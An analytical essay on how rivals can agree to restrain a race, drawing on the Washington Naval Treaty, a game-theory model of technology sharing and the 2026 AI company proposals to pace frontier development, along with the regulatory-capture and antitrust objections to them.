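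The table assumes that the lead would stay at 40 points if the race continued. A freeze helps the leader if the lead would otherwise shrink, and the follower if it would otherwise grow. An agreement is therefore easiest when each side fears that its relative position would worsen if the race continued. If American officials expect self-improvement to widen the gap while Chinese officials expect to catch up by copying, at least one side is wrong, but both will want to keep racing.

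A leader may also lose from the terms that are best overall. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) models people with different incomes who care how far their visible spending is above or below other people's. If they compare themselves only with those above them, limiting everyone's spending to maximise total welfare makes the richest person worse off. Hopkins compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river and harms only those downstream. If people also enjoy being ahead, everyone can gain from such limits, because even the richest spend partly to stay ahead.

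So a leader worried about its pursuer can gain from mutual restraint, while one that feels secure may need another reason to agree, such as a shared danger. Compensation is awkward in Hopkins's model because paying the rich to accept the limit would mean taxing the poor. In the two bargains below, the stronger side instead made concessions to the weaker one, because the weaker side could still cause trouble.

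### Fixed ratios: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap 66 ships, some of them unfinished. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 largely followed his plan. It limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. With few exceptions, none of the five could start building another of these ships for ten years.

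US naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923. Demobilisation after the war explains part of the drop, but the United States also cancelled most of a huge building programme. Japan had been spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy, so it also had a lot to save.

Japan's naval leaders had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew its government would settle for the lower figure. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, their larger fleets would have struggled to attack Japan, so the promise made their naval advantage less threatening while the ratio preserved it. Japan also had reason to think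 the gap would widen without a treaty, because the American economy was far larger.

Competition soon moved to ships whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and all five navies built more of them. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The United States, Britain and Japan capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930.

Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start. Their influence grew after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the government began to demand equality. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. A fixed ratio can save money for years, but it gives the weaker side a permanent grievance and no way to earn a larger share.

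A ratio of AI chips would also be a less reliable limit than a ratio of battleship tonnage. A ton of battleship was about as useful in 1930 as in 1922, but better methods can greatly increase what a chip can do within a year. Two countries could therefore keep to a 5:3 ratio of chips while the gap between their models changed greatly. The promise about bases may be a more useful precedent. A promise not to use AI against the other side's nuclear forces would similarly make a lead less threatening, although it would be much harder to verify than the promise about bases.

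### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also pay for restraint with knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, model two states doing AI research. Research costs money, may produce a useful discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery might turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting cost for the loser. The states could avoid the race through this bargain:

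1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

The leader is then certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and both have fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

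The bargain sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep to it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win anyway. Lower stakes can make the bargain harder to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything. If everyday discoveries are valuable enough, both states race regardless of the gap.

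Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing works. Suppose the laggard would give up permanently once it fell five discoveries behind. Under a cash deal the gap keeps growing, and at five the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it resumes racing at four. The leader expects that, so it stops paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing keeps the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to race. Letting the laggard use the leader's models over the internet would have the same weakness as cash, because the leader could cut off access once it was far enough ahead.

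Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first proposed only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a system of haves and have-nots, and the final text also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees explain part of that restraint. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, so sharing technology can increase the proliferation it is supposed to reduce.

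That risk would be greater with AI, because useful and dangerous AI systems are built with largely the same methods. China would also have to give up more than most of the treaty's signatories did, because it is a close second, and under the model's bargain the laggard stops its own research and lets the leader win. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the 1968 treaty until 1992. A smaller exchange seems more realistic. The United States could share safety methods, drug research and reports of software flaws, and China could limit its largest training runs while continuing other research.

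### What the AI companies proposed in 2026

On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed within days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei among the signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They are asking for preparations, not a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

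The government had already shown that it could restrict companies without an agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
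2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him the same day (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government signed up. Shortly before, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

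In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei rejected a complete pause and wanted to keep US controls on chip exports to China. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait immediately and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which may be why Anthropic's wait is so much shorter.

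An equal wait, like a freeze, preserves existing leads. If every company waits 60 days, one that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. If only American companies wait, and they lead Chinese ones by six months, their lead could disappear after three generations of models with a 60-day wait for each, or after two with a 90-day wait. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could do other research while they wait and Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy.

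### Is the leader writing the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself. In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to his proposals outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier Amodei essay also described safety rules as a way for Anthropic to strengthen its position.

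The objection is serious. In the table of terms above, a freeze is the leader's best result, so a selfish leader and a worried one would propose the same thing. Rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

Part of the reply is that regulated industries can still do well, as Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Anthropic's competitors also supported the September plan, although a freeze would keep them behind. But they are all established companies that would benefit from a rule that kept newcomers out. Huang's dissent doesn't settle anything either, because Nvidia earns more when its customers race.

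Since everyone's stance matches their interests, it is more useful to judge proposals by their terms than by their supporters' motives. Congress could make the company with the most capable model wait longer than the others. That would reduce the company's lead, and its reaction would show how much it cares about the danger compared with keeping that lead.

### Newcomers, delay and cheating

Sacks also objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. California's 2025 AI safety law deals with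 part of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. How the threshold should change depends on the law's purpose. It should rise as the leaders advance if the aim is to slow the race between them, but may need to fall as training methods improve if the aim is to prevent dangerous models.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 62 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 60-day delay would result in about a million more deaths. The November plan would delay each new generation of models.

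A 60-day delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8,000 would save, on average, about as many lives as it is estimated to lose. For a disaster that killed 1% of humanity, it would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 80. The estimate of lives lost is probably too high, since clinical trials take years and a model released 60 days later may not delay a cure by that long. But a delay that nobody uses to make AI safer has only downsides. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, and that today's models are worth studying.

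The strongest objection to an international agreement is that China would cheat. China is behind, so secret progress would be especially valuable to it. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking lasted only a few years, and Chinese companies have allegedly used fraud to copy American models. Chinese employees who exposed a violation would also take a much greater risk than American employees, who can publish open letters and talk to journalists, so the same agreement could bind the United States more tightly than China.

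These are good reasons not to rely on a promise, but they are weaker reasons to reject a limit on something visible, such as very large training runs, if the United States can resume its own quickly. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the bargain works under some assumptions even though the leader can't see the laggard's research at all, because the laggard may decide that secret research is too expensive or that an accident would expose it. Amodei's first two steps don't depend on China's cooperation, though China could still gain ground while American companies waited.

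### When restraint is a cartel

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

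US law treats similar behaviour differently depending on how it comes about. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Competitors may generally campaign together for a law, even one that would help them. Acting alike isn't enough to prove a conspiracy, so the subscribers need evidence of an agreement. A private agreement to develop AI more slowly would be much riskier, because courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output.

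Good intentions may not make such a deal legal. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Agreements to slow technology can also harm the public. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. If the accusation was true, the agreement saved the carmakers money and made the air dirtier for everyone else.

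A court or regulator can apply the same test as before and ask what happens to outsiders. Suppose a 60-day wait costs customers $2 billion and raises the companies' profits by $1 billion. If it also lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves the public $5 billion on average. Outsiders gain $3 billion overall, so the higher profits don't make the agreement to wait a cartel. But this conclusion depends on the estimate of the danger, which shouldn't come only from the companies that profit.

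Nobody will know that figure precisely, so the details of the agreement matter too.

| Question | Points to protecting outsiders | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| **What do the companies limit?** | A specific dangerous step, such as using an untested model to build the next | Prices, customers or research in general |
| **When does the limit end?** | When a model passes published tests | When the companies choose |
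| **Who checks?** | Independent evaluators who publish their findings | The companies themselves |
| **How does it treat newcomers?** | Only those that create the same danger face the limit | It adds costs unrelated to danger |

By these standards, states can make agreements that companies can't. The United States and Britain could lawfully divide battleship tonnage with Japan. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to divide AI computing power in fixed shares, it would look like an ordinary cartel. A law imposing the same waiting period on all of them would remove the need for a private deal, but Congress would have to ask the questions in the table about the bill, especially if one of the companies had drafted it.
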